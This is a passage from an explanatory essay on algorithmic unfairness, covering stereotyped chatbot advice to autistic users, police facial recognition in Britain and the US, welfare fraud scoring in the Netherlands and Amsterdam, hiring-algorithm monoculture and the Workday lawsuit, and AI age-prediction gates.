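Telling a model that the user was autistic significantly changed its advice in 36 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended declining social invitations 74.4% of the time for autistic users and 15.5% of the time otherwise. On average, the six models were about 2.4 times as likely to recommend declining when the user was autistic. Most of them also steered autistic users away from dates, confrontations and new experiences.

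The stereotypes may not have caused all of this. If a model simply treated "autistic" as meaning "introverted", the two descriptions should change its advice most in the same dilemmas. This was roughly true for some stereotypes, but each model's average correlation between the two effects was only between 0.01 and 0.33. The models may also tend to give cautious advice to anyone who appears vulnerable.

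Wohn and colleagues showed examples of a model's advice to 11 autistic adults, who disagreed about it. One was furious that the model had discouraged a user from asking someone out. Another welcomed cautious advice because it might prevent burnout. A third complained that the advice protected people without helping them to be themselves. Several viewed the advice more favorably after reading the model's reasons, though a persuasive explanation does not show that the advice was good. Most said they would still tell a chatbot that they were autistic.

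Eleven people cannot represent all autistic users, but their disagreement explains why the 2.4-fold difference does not by itself prove harm. Some of the dilemmas involved tired or anxious users, for whom staying home might be sensible. The stronger objection is that the models so often gave the same cautious advice to people who had not said they wanted it. One participant said this approach "takes a statistic and smears it across everybody".

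### Explaining someone's distress by their identity

An AI system's reply can be safe and sympathetic and still stereotype the person who receives it. Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAIssionate Other*, tested this with 1,307 social media posts by people in distress, most of whom wrote about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. None of the posts mentioned the writer's race, religion, sexuality, gender identity, disability or immigration status. Goel and colleagues changed only the opening, adding one sentence such as "I'm an immigrant" or "I'm White". They used nine marginalized identities, four majority ones, two neutral descriptions ("student" and "teacher") and a version with nothing added.

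The six models, which included Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-4o mini, were about equally safe whichever identity the writer stated. Each model's rates of recognizing a suicide risk and of giving crisis service details differed by less than two percentage points between marginalized and majority identities. Refusal rates were nearly as close, and no model refused marginalized writers more often.

But Gemini 3.8 Flash attributed the distress to a marginalized identity in 4.6% of replies to one set of posts and 8.7% of replies to another, compared with 0.5% and 0.3% for majority identities. The figures for Qwen3.5 9B were almost the same as Gemini's, while the other four models showed much smaller differences or almost none. The rates were highest for immigrants, whose distress Gemini attributed to their being immigrants in 14% of replies to the first set and 34% to the second.

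In one example, a writer was worried about money, their health and their relationship. The model acknowledged the writer's "financial worries" when the writer was White, but replaced those words with "your immigration status" when the writer was an immigrant, though the writer had never said their status was a problem. Such replies rarely included help specific to the writer's group. The models suggested a service for that group in 15% to 28% of replies to LGBTQ+ writers, but in fewer than 3% of replies to immigrants.

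The test may encourage this mistake. People usually mention things because they are relevant, so a reader of a post that opens with "I'm an immigrant" could reasonably expect that to be connected to the writer's distress. Discrimination also contributes to distress in many marginalized groups, which makes the guess more plausible for an immigrant than for a White person. But neither point justifies replacing the cause the writer gave with a different one. Goel and colleagues did not ask recipients how the replies made them feel, so their evidence covers only what the models did.

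### When adapting to identity is useful

Ignoring what users say about themselves would not solve these problems. As Wohn and colleagues point out, few people would tell a chatbot that they are autistic unless they expected it to make a difference. For some medical questions, age or sex changes the right answer. Such adaptation is hard to separate from stereotyping when both are responses to the same statement by the user.

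One test is whether the user's identity is relevant to the question. If a user asks about a benefit whose rules are the same for women and men, any difference in the answers they get is a mistake. Identity may be relevant when a gay user is in distress, because a helpline for LGBTQ+ people could help. Suggesting the helpline doesn't assume anything about why the person is unhappy, and they can ignore the suggestion.

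When identity might be relevant, a model should weigh it against what the user has said. Abbasi and colleagues' α is a useful way to think about that weighting, although they did not design it for advice. A model given only the fact that a user is autistic has little else to go on, but α should fall as the user adds details. "I am introverted" is a good reason to suggest a quiet evening, but "I am autistic" is a much weaker one and should count for almost nothing once the user says they enjoy parties. In the immigrant example, the model let the group label override a detail the writer had supplied.

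When it is unclear whether a user's identity is relevant, a model can ask. Goel and colleagues distinguish between acknowledging an identity, exploring whether it matters, and asserting that it explains someone's distress. They also tried a longer prompt, developed with a clinician, that told models how to acknowledge what a writer had disclosed and assess the writer's safety. The share of replies that blamed a marginalized identity fell from 1.9% to 0.3% on one set of posts and from 3.6% to 0.8% on the other. However, the models also mentioned identity less overall, so they may have lost some useful adaptation.

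Users could also decide how a model uses their identity. Some of the autistic participants preferred to describe particular traits or needs instead of giving a label, and others wanted a menu where they could enter and edit this information. Wohn and colleagues add that people should be able to withdraw a disclosure without deleting the whole conversation. These options all take effort to use, and someone asking for help may not know what kind of advice they need.

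A user who sees only one answer also cannot tell whether the disclosure changed it. One participant suggested asking the question with and without the disclosure and comparing the answers. Researchers use this method, but it is a lot to expect of someone deciding whether to go out for drinks. Developers could run the comparison themselves and tell users how a disclosure tends to change the advice.

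## Who is watched and investigated

People who walk past a police camera or claim a benefit can rarely choose whether a system checks them, whereas chatbot users can choose what to tell it about themselves. Surveillance is unequal when members of one group are more likely than others to go past a scanner, appear in a database that police search, or be investigated.

Surveillance burdens people in three ways. People who are watched lose privacy and may avoid places where they expect cameras. False alerts, the only one of the three burdens that error rates cover, make innocent people explain themselves to an officer. Under selective enforcement, a system correctly flags some people for conduct that goes unnoticed in others who aren't being watched.

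### The same error rate, ten times the alerts

Suppose police cameras use software that produces one false match in every 1,000 scans. The cameras scan each member of one group of 10,000 people once a month and each member of another group of the same size ten times a month.

| | One scan a month | Ten scans a month |
|---|---|---|
| Scans of the group per year | 120,000 | 1,200,000 |
| False alerts per year | 120 | 1,200 |
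| Chance that a given member gets at least one | about 1% | about 11% |

The last row assumes that every scan is a separate chance of a false match. But someone who looks like a wanted person may set off alerts repeatedly, so fewer people would each bear more of the burden.

Cutting the false match rate to one in 10,000 would reduce the alerts to 12 and 120, still a tenfold difference. Even with perfect software, police would watch one group much more closely, and selective enforcement would continue. Suppose 100 people in each group have skipped a court date, and a camera recognizes half of the wanted people who pass it. In a month, police would find about 50 wanted people in the group they scan once and nearly all 100 in the group they scan ten times.

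### Live cameras in Britain

Live face recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. Thirteen British police forces used it by the end of 2025, according to the radio station Vibe 107.6, and the home secretary plans to increase the number of camera vans from 10 to 50.

London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces with live facial recognition between September 2024 and September 2025, leading to 962 arrests. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports only ten false alerts. Officers did not stop four of the people wrongly flagged, spoke to the other six for under five minutes each, and arrested none of them. The force immediately deletes the biometric data of people it is not looking for.

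The number of faces police scan per arrest varies widely. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) gives figures for a six-month trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) covers a £320,000 trial by London's railway police. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) lists individual sessions, including one in the city center on December 29, 2025.

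| Deployment | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 962 | about 3,100 |
| Croydon fixed cameras | over 470,000 | 173 | about 2,700 |
| London rail trial | over 500,000 | none directly from a match | – |
| Manchester, one session | 34,400 | 3 | about 11,500 |

One scan followed by deletion is a small imposition. Whether an arrest justifies thousands of them depends partly on the crime, and police say the people arrested in Croydon included some wanted for kidnap and rape.

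Even a correct alert can lead police to stop someone who has done nothing wrong. Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police's use of live facial recognition branded "chilling" by campaigners* states that most of the people flagged in London were not wanted for arrest. Watchlists also include people who must obey court-imposed conditions. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, London officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions. The other 27 had apparently done nothing wrong that day, though many people would still accept those stops.

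### Who passes the cameras

Eight of the ten people falsely flagged by facial recognition in London were Black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Even if 40% of the faces scanned were Black and every innocent passer-by faced the same risk of a false alert, eight or more of ten false alerts would fall on Black people only about 1% of the time.

The algorithm may produce more false matches for Black faces, but the make-up of the watchlist could also contribute to false matches. A passer-by is more likely to resemble someone on the list if it contains many people of the same ethnicity, age and sex. If Black people are over-represented on the list, Black passers-by could therefore trigger more false alerts.

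Evidence about where police deploy the cameras is harder to interpret. Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, counted 180 deployments in 2024, 92 of them in areas where the Black share of the population was above the city's average. Computer Weekly's *Met Police to deploy permanent facial recognition tech in Croydon* puts that average at 13.5%, and the share at 34% to 40% in deployment areas in Haringey, Lewisham and Croydon.

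Whether 92 out of 180 is disproportionate depends on how many areas of London have an above-average Black population. If half of them do, random deployments would give about the same result. If only a third do, police appear to favor those areas. An area's residents are also a poor guide to who walks past a camera on a busy shopping street. The direct test would compare the ethnic make-up of the people scanned in each place with that of the city, but Manchester's register has columns for faces, alerts and outcomes, not ethnicity.

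The Metropolitan Police told Computer Weekly that it has used the cameras in all 32 London boroughs and sends them where the threat to public safety is greatest. That is a reasonable way to choose locations if the force can measure the threat independently of where it already polices most. Law-abiding people in those places still bear the burden, though they may also gain most from any fall in crime.

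Handheld devices could make unequal scanning harder to detect. In November 2026, 100 London officers were testing software for scanning people's faces on the street, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026). Officers choose each person they scan, so a record of where scans took place would not reveal a tendency to pick members of one group.

### When a group is recognized too well

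Essex Police paused its live facial recognition cameras after a study found a clear case of selective enforcement. University of Cambridge researchers recruited nearly 200 people to walk past the cameras during a real deployment. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that the system correctly identified about half of those on the watchlist. It recognized men more often than women, and Black participants significantly more often than those from other ethnic groups.

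The system missed Black people least often. Matt Bland, one of the researchers, pointed out that an offender passing the Essex cameras was more likely to be identified if they were Black. An accuracy table would show Black people as the group the system served best, even though a missed match on a police watchlist lets a wanted person pass unidentified.

A wanted person can object that white offenders more often got away, even if they had no right to escape and the police treated them no worse than they deserved. Essex Police could meet that objection by recognizing everyone else equally well, and it now believes that an updated algorithm has corrected the problem.

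The study's evidence on false matches is less conclusive. Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias* reports that four of the six false matches were of Black people, who accounted for 23.8% of the observations. Chance alone would produce an imbalance that large about 3% of the time, and the researchers called the finding suggestive. Essex Police (2026) nevertheless concluded that neither this study nor one by the National Physical Laboratory found evidence of disproportionate false identification. Six errors are too few to establish or rule out a racial difference.

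### Wrongful arrests in the United States

In the best-known American cases, police had a picture of an unknown suspect and searched a database for similar faces. One Florida database held more than 38.5 million images by 2022. If two different people's pictures had a one-in-a-million chance of matching, a search of that database would return about 38 lookalikes.

The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which the American Civil Liberties Union filed for a Florida man named Robert Dillon, explains how a photo line-up can then repeat the error:

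1. The software lists the people in the database who look most like the suspect. If the suspect is not in the database, everyone on the list is innocent.
2. An officer puts one of these candidates in a line-up, surrounded by people chosen because they resemble the candidate.
3. The candidate is therefore usually the person in the line-up who looks most like the suspect, and the witness picks them.

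The witness appears to confirm the match but has only responded to the same resemblance that produced it. According to the complaint, 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States followed false matches, and in more than half of them a witness picked the wrong person from a line-up.

Dillon's case began with grainy footage of a man who had tried to lure a child from a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. He alleges that the officer who sought the warrant did not disclose that the image was poor or that license plate data suggested Dillon's vehicles had not been in the area. Police held him overnight, and prosecutors pursued the case for months before dropping it. These are a plaintiff's allegations, which no court has tested yet.

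Other people spent months in custody. Police arrested Angela Lipps at her Tennessee home in July 2025 over frauds in North Dakota, and she stayed in jail until a judge dismissed the charges on December 24 (Vagle, *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*). In her lawsuit, Lipps alleges that police treated a facial recognition match as grounds for arrest without corroborating evidence (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). The Jacksonville sheriff's office held Jalil Richardson for nearly three months before prosecutors dropped all charges in May 2026.

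Fortune (2025), citing a *Washington Post* investigation, reported that seven of the eight people in an earlier set of cases were Black. Higher false match rates for Black people could explain some of this, as could more searches for Black suspects or the greater number of cameras the *Post* found in Black neighborhoods. We cannot separate these causes using publicized cases, because nobody knows how many searches police ran on each group. Whatever caused the matches, poor police work made the consequences worse. Officers failed to check alibis in six of the eight cases.

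The choice of database also affects who is at risk of being investigated. The Innocence Project's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets It Wrong* cites a 2016 finding by Georgetown University researchers that police arrest African Americans disproportionately, so databases of arrest photographs are likely to over-represent them. Searching driver's license photographs instead would spread that risk more evenly, but it would add millions of people whom police have never arrested.

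Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent check. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. On November 6, 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss his wrongful-arrest lawsuit over a face recognition match. Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which cites Reuters. The judge also denied the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they violated clearly established law.

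The early-stage ruling lets the case continue but does not decide whether the detective, who denies wrongdoing, is liable. It also does not bind other courts. Its practical effect will depend on what counts as corroboration. If a line-up built around the software's candidate is enough, most of the known wrongful arrests could still have happened. Detroit and Indiana prohibit arrests based only on a match followed by a photo line-up.

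### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Governments also use software to choose which benefit claims to investigate. In 2013, the Dutch tax authority began scoring childcare benefit claims for risk. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the system used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as one of its risk factors, and that officials reviewed the highest-scoring claims by hand without learning why the scores were high.

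Investigations were ruinous for many families. The tax authority stopped payments while it investigated and could demand back the whole benefit over a minor error, such as a missing signature. Tens of thousands of parents were affected, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The Dutch data protection authority found the use of nationality discriminatory and later fined the tax authority.

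Some affected parents' claims did contain mistakes. A parent whose form lacked a signature still suffered from selective enforcement if Dutch parents with the same omission escaped review. Counting only false accusations of fraud would miss that parent, and detecting missing signatures more accurately would not have helped. The penalty was also far too harsh for the mistake, and would have been even if officials had checked everybody.

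### How checks create the records that justify more checks

An agency knows most about the people it has already investigated. In an invented example, an agency has 10,000 claims from each of two groups, and 5% of the claims in each group contain a serious error.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims checked | 2,000 | 500 |
| Errors found | 100 | 25 |
| Errors found per check | 5% | 5% |
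| Errors found per claim received | 1% | 0.25% |

If the agency treats unchecked claims as correct, group A looks four times as risky as group B. If it divides next year's 2,500 checks in proportion to the errors it has found, it will again check 2,000 claims from A and 500 from B, and will probably find the same imbalance. Checking only claims from A would be worse, because the agency would then learn nothing more about B.

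In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues showed that a system that learns from the crimes officers discover can keep sending them back to the same neighborhoods regardless of the true crime rates. Adding crimes reported by the public to the data weakened the loop but did not remove it. These findings come from a mathematical model, which shows how such a loop can arise but does not measure its size in any city.

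Face recognition can create a similar loop, because an arrest adds the person's photograph to the database and makes them a possible match in every later search. Even a mistaken arrest can leave a lasting record. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes an innocent Jacksonville man whose police report remained after a judge ordered it expunged.

The two groups in the table have the same number of errors per check, but this shows that they are equally risky only if officials picked claims at random within each group. If they checked ordinary claims from A and only the most suspicious ones from B, B's error rate would overstate its risk. The best remedy is to check a small random sample of everyone, but that means investigating people whom nobody has reason to suspect.

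### Could better targeting mean fewer investigations?

Defenders of these systems can argue that without good targeting, agencies would usually still watch people but target them badly. Suppose an agency wants to find 250 serious errors among 10,000 claims, of which 5% have one. With random checks, it must investigate 5,000 people, 4,750 of whom have done nothing seriously wrong. If a quarter of the people flagged by a tool have made serious errors, the agency needs to investigate only 1,000 people, 750 of whom have done nothing seriously wrong.

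This can help even the group that the tool treats worse. For example, if the claimants belong to two equally large and equally risky groups, 500 of the 750 innocent people investigated might come from one group and 250 from the other. The tool is unequal, but random checks would have investigated about 2,375 innocent people from each group, so someone in the less favored group could sensibly prefer the tool.

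There is a similar argument for cameras. The Manchester session produced 11 alerts from 34,400 faces, and all 11 appear to have been correct. Officers who relied on hunches might have stopped more innocent people. The Metropolitan Police says that crime in the area of the Croydon trial fell by 10.5% from the same period a year earlier. But crime might have fallen anyway, and a comparison with similar areas without cameras would be more informative.

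The argument depends on the agency doing fewer checks. If it uses the tool to find more errors with the same 5,000 investigations, innocent people gain much less, and they may gain nothing if the tool predicts poorly.

In 2023, Amsterdam tested Smart Check, a model the city had built to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation, on real applications. *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* published a joint investigation of the results in 2025. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and past benefits, and left out nationality, gender and age. But it was trained on earlier investigations, and the first version wrongly flagged migrants more often than other people. The developers gave some of those past cases more weight and others less until the gap largely disappeared.

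The city then ran the adjusted model on nearly 1,600 new applications. The bias returned, but the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. It also did no better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate, and it did not reduce the number of investigations. Amsterdam abandoned the project.

Amsterdam's pilot failed even though its developers had tried unusually hard to be fair, and the problems appeared only when they tested the model on new applicants. One failure does not show that targeting can never spare innocent people, but other agencies that promise it will should publish evidence. They should report how many people they investigated in each group before and after adopting a tool, how often those investigations found something serious, and how long they withheld payments from people they later cleared. Random checks alongside the tool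 would show what it misses. For cameras, police would need to record who passes as well as whom they stop, preferably by having observers count a sample by eye, so that measuring unequal surveillance does not require collecting more facial data.

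## Who is shut out across many services

A bad decision does less damage when the person can go elsewhere. A loan applicant rejected by one bank can try others, but has no access to credit if every bank rejects them. Exclusion here means losing access to a whole kind of good, such as credit or paid work, rather than being rejected once. It may become more likely under monoculture, when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or on algorithms that share parts.

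### Ten lenders and one model

Suppose every lender rejects 20% of applicants, and everybody applies to all of them.

| Number of lenders | Rejected by all, if lenders decide independently | Rejected by all, if they share one model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5 |
| 2 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 5 |
| 5 | about 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 5 |
| 10 | about 1 in 10 million | 1 in 5 |

Each lender's own records would look the same either way.

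Real lenders fall somewhere between the two columns. They look at similar credit histories, so a person with large unpaid debts will do badly almost everywhere. Human decision-makers also tend to agree, partly because they share prejudices, but not completely. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) cites a study by Kline and colleagues in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. An applicant could avoid much of that bias by applying to other firms, but not if all the firms used the same biased software. By 2021 one vendor of hiring software, HireVue, had 700 corporate customers, including more than 30% of the Fortune 100.

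### Why total exclusion matters

Creel and Hellman made an influential case against monoculture in 2022. According to Hedden and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Creel and Hellman think it is wrong to shut people out of a whole market even if those people share no race, sex or other recognized group. One of their proposals would make it illegal for a single company's algorithm to dominate a whole sector of hiring or lending.

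Hedden and Raghavan also retell a case from Cathy O'Neil's book on harmful algorithms. Kyle Behm was rejected for job after job. He eventually learned that all the firms used the same hiring algorithm, which seemed to have marked him down because of a mental health condition.

Bommasani and colleagues explain the harm using Anderson's relational theory of equality. People who cannot get work, education or credit from anyone cannot take part in society as equals, and others may come to look down on them. On this account, being refused one job or loan is not a harm if enough other opportunities remain, but being refused all of them is.

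That threshold seems too sharp. A person who loses the only well-paid job in town has suffered a setback, even if a worse job is available. Bommasani and colleagues allow that losing most opportunities may be enough in some settings, and they study total exclusion as the extreme case.

### Measuring outcome homogenization

Outcome homogenization means that the same people receive bad outcomes from all decision-makers more often than independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues measure it as a ratio:

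*H* = (share of people who get a bad outcome from every decision-maker) / (the decision-makers' rates of bad outcomes, multiplied together)

If two lenders each reject 20% of applicants and decide independently, both will reject 4% of applicants. If both actually reject 12%, *H* is 12 / 4 = 3. *H* would be 1 if the decisions were independent.

Dividing by the expected rate keeps *H* from rising just because the decision-makers are harsh or inaccurate. But an *H* above 1 doesn't show that they share an algorithm, because unconnected decision-makers can respond to the same real difference between applicants. Suppose half of all applicants are risky and half are safe, and two unconnected lenders each reject 36% of the risky ones and 4% of the safe ones. Each lender rejects 20% overall, so the expected share rejected by both is 20% × 20%, or 4%. The actual share is the average of 36% × 36% and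 4% × 4%, or about 6.6%, which makes *H* about 1.6.

Counting only mistaken rejections would remove some of this effect, but not all of it, because some people are harder than others for any model to judge. The more informative test is to compare *H* between systems that share components and otherwise similar systems that don't.

### What happens when models share parts

Bommasani and colleagues first ran that comparison with training data. Their datasets included 1,000 German credit records and US census data on 3.6 million people. They trained three models on the census data to predict whether a person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. In one version all three models learned from the same people, and in the other each learned from a different random sample. They treated a wrong prediction as a bad outcome, so they counted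 a person as failed by the whole system if all three predictions about them were wrong.

Sharing training data generally raised homogenization (*H*), although error rates were almost identical with shared and separate data, so an accuracy audit would have found almost no difference. In some cases, including some census results, separate samples produced as much homogenization or more. *H* was also higher for individuals than for racial groups, where it stayed close to 1. An audit that only compares racial groups could miss people whom every model gets wrong.

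Sharing a model had less predictable effects. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks. Bommasani and colleagues used one called CLIP to build two classifiers, which judged whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace. These classifiers failed on the same people less often than classifiers trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suspect that the classifiers trained from scratch all learned the quirks of the celebrity photographs, their only training data, while CLIP's much broader training partly protected its classifiers from this.

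Homogenization also depended on how developers adapted the foundation model. For both CLIP and the language model RoBERTa, leaving the model unchanged and training a small classifier on top of it produced more homogenization than retraining the whole model. But a third method, which left 99.92% of RoBERTa's parameters unchanged, produced about as much homogenization as retraining all of them. How much systems have in common is therefore a poor guide to how often they will fail the same people.

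These experiments support only the claim that shared components can concentrate errors on the same people without changing any system's error rate. None of them involved several employers judging one applicant, and a person whose job, income and insurance were all mispredicted was not refused anything.

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues went on to study commercial products in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023). Across 11 datasets of text, images and speech, they regularly found cases that every available system got wrong. When one product improved, it was mostly on cases that a competitor already handled correctly, so the number that every product got wrong rarely dropped. In a separate test on photographs of skin conditions, the models' shared failures differed by skin tone in a way that doctors' did not. These results are better evidence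 about real systems, but they are still counts of errors on test items. Nobody appears to have published a comparable count of people rejected by every lender or employer in a market, which would require linking each person's records across companies.

### Ten people and no jobs

Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared algorithm makes decisions more alike, but deny that this shuts more people out of work. If 100 candidates apply for 90 jobs, one at each of 90 firms, ten people will go without a job whatever the firms do. With a shared ranking, the first firm hires the top candidate, the second hires the runner-up, and so on down the list. The runner-up therefore loses very little when the first firm rejects them.

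A shared algorithm can change who loses out, but Hedden and Raghavan argue that it doesn't generally make things worse for any given person. For example, if three candidates apply to two firms with one job each, a shared algorithm can rank them in six ways, and candidate C is last in two of them. Two separate algorithms can produce 36 pairs of rankings, and C gets no job in 12 of them. If nothing is known about the algorithms, C's risk of getting no job is one in three either way.

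The same reasoning applies to social groups. It is tempting to think that a group of ten can lose out entirely under separate algorithms only if all 90 algorithms put its members at the bottom, which would be an extraordinary coincidence. But a candidate whom every firm ranks second can still end up with no job, because each firm may prefer someone different. Which system is more likely to exclude a whole group depends on what the algorithms are like:

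- If every available algorithm puts some group at the very bottom, sharing one is certain to exclude a whole group, while separate algorithms may not.
- If no algorithm is that biased, sharing one cannot exclude a whole group, while separate algorithms still could by chance.

Hedden and Raghavan add that a bias in one shared algorithm should be easier to find and remove than one that emerges from 90 algorithms. Their argument refutes the claim that monoculture must exclude more groups. However, it concerns cases in which no member of a group gets a job, and most complaints of discrimination are about a group getting fewer jobs than it should.

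A critic could also object that monoculture leaves the same people unemployed year after year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm will respond to new qualifications and recent work, and that separate algorithms can also keep rejecting the same person. Suppose one firm ranks candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. If each hires its top choice, B gets no job, even if both firms reverse their rankings the next year. This reply is less convincing in Behm's case. If an algorithm marks people down for a lasting health condition, new qualifications may not make up for it, and every firm that shares the algorithm will repeat the mistake.

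### Where places are not fixed

The argument about 90 jobs assumes that the number of jobs is fixed. Hedden and Raghavan concede that if every firm hired anyone who scored above a fixed cutoff, more people would find work under separate algorithms, but only because there would then be more jobs. They see no reason to expect that in hiring. They extend the argument to college places, where it holds fairly well, and to lending, arguing that lenders have roughly fixed sums to lend and borrowers can take on only so much debt.

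Lending fits less well. A lender that judges an applicant to be a good risk can often raise more money, and it usually decides by whether the applicant passes a cutoff, as in the ten-lender example. Bank accounts and welfare benefits fit worse still. A bank can open one more account without closing anyone else's, and a benefit is normally due to everyone who meets the conditions. If a shared fraud score blocks a person from every bank, or wrongly stops a benefit, no other applicant takes their place, so a shared mistake can increase the total number of people who go without. Hedden and Raghavan's counter-example has the same structure. Every film award can go to the same actor, so identical juries would leave more actors with no award.

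Independent lending decisions can also do harm. If ten lenders decide independently and each mistakenly approves 20% of the applicants who cannot repay, about 89% of those applicants will get at least one offer, and many will end up with a debt they can't manage. Some of the people whom a shared model excludes are therefore better off. The aim should be to give wrongly rejected people another real chance, and variety among lenders is a crude way to do that.

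Creel prefers that individual firms add some randomness to their screening, so that no applicant fails everywhere for the same reason. In a market with a fixed number of places, this shifts exclusion from some applicants to others, which she would consider fairer than always excluding the same people. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness requires a lottery when some candidates are better qualified than others.

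### What a shared algorithm never learns

Hedden and Raghavan find it more convincing to object that monoculture wastes information. If a shared algorithm underrates a good candidate, there is no other algorithm that might rate them correctly. They cite a model by Kleinberg and Raghavan in which two firms each switch to a shared algorithm because it is more accurate than their own, but the average quality of the people they hire falls.

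The loss can grow over time. Suppose people repeatedly choose between two options, always taking the one with the better record so far. If the better option starts with a run of bad luck, everyone may abandon it and never find out that it was better. When several groups keep separate records, each has its own chance to find the better option. Hedden and Raghavan prove that over a long enough series of choices, groups with separate records identify the better option more often than groups that share one.

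Similarly, if the first few recruiters on a hiring platform happen to scroll past a candidate's profile, the platform may rate the candidate as low quality and stop showing the profile. Firms cannot all employ the same person, so they have to try some different candidates. But separate algorithms still did better than one comparable shared algorithm in simulations with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring.

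One possible remedy is to pool the information. When the simulated firms shared an algorithm that combined the information from all the separate ones, they hired better people than under either of the other arrangements. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that building such an algorithm may be impractical, since someone would first have to do all the work that the separate ones require. Another remedy is to give a bonus to candidates about whom little is known. Hedden and Raghavan cite a study by Li and colleagues, based on hiring data from a Fortune 500 company, in which an algorithm that gave this bonus chose a more demographically diverse set of candidates than algorithms that took the highest estimates. The loss of information may therefore do the most harm to groups that employers have seldom hired, which gives critics of monoculture a better argument than the number of rejections alone.

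### *Mobley v. Workday*

A US lawsuit may test how the law treats one vendor whose software screens applicants for many employers. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, claiming its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). More than 11,500 organizations use Workday's software.

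No court has yet decided whether Workday's hiring software discriminates. On May 16, 2025, the court provisionally allowed older applicants to bring their age claims together as an opt-in "collective", which more than 15,000 people have joined. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company. *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software* (Sunil, 2026) says the claims then before the court included disability discrimination and breaches of California employment law.

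Workday and the applicants suing it are now disputing whether applicants can sue as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings Workday made on November 10. One asks Judge Rita Lin to break up the age collective. The other opposes nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims, which Workday says would include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that the hearing on the collective is set for March 9, 2027. If the judge breaks up the collective, its members would have to sue individually.

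Workday says it is a vendor that "made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. It says that two companies built the three disputed features using different data, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. In effect, the company denies that its customers form a monoculture. Bommasani and colleagues' results suggest that neither side can settle this from the software alone, because systems with shared parts sometimes fail the same people and sometimes don't. Outcomes for the same applicants at different employers would be better evidence. A single applicant sees only their own rejections, so breaking up the group of plaintiffs would make a pattern across employers harder to prove.

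### Gates that guess a user's age

Some services decide what a person may use by inferring who they are. Age prediction, now a common example, is meant to protect children who give a false birthday, but it also restricts some adults by mistake.

ChatGPT estimates whether each account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists signals such as the general topics a user discusses, the times of day they use the service and how long the account has existed. The prediction can override the date of birth a user gave. It can also change, so an adult may lose access to the adult version after using it for some time. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), ChatGPT defaults to the restricted version when a user's age is uncertain.

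A misclassified adult keeps the account but gets ChatGPT for Teens. This version limits graphic violence, sexual or romantic roleplay and some other content, and may restrict some features. It can also add break reminders and suggestions to use a study mode for homework, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens*. To get the adult version back, the user verifies their age through Persona, an outside company that may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only the result and age information such as a date of birth.

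In January 2026 OpenAI wrote that wrongly restricted users would "always have a fast, simple way" to restore full access with a selfie. According to its later help page, adults can verify their age at any time if an updated age prediction has restricted their account, but the option may not be available in other situations.

Meta's software searches Instagram accounts for clues to a user's age, such as birthday messages and mentions of school grades, even if the profile gives an adult's date of birth. In some countries it also scans photos and videos for visual signs of age. Meta says this is not facial recognition because the software does not identify anyone (*New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences*, 2026). On November 9, 2026, Meta announced that it was extending the checks to Instagram users worldwide. It will also use them more on Facebook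 and Threads (Holt, *Meta is expanding AI age detection for Instagram teen accounts*, 2026).

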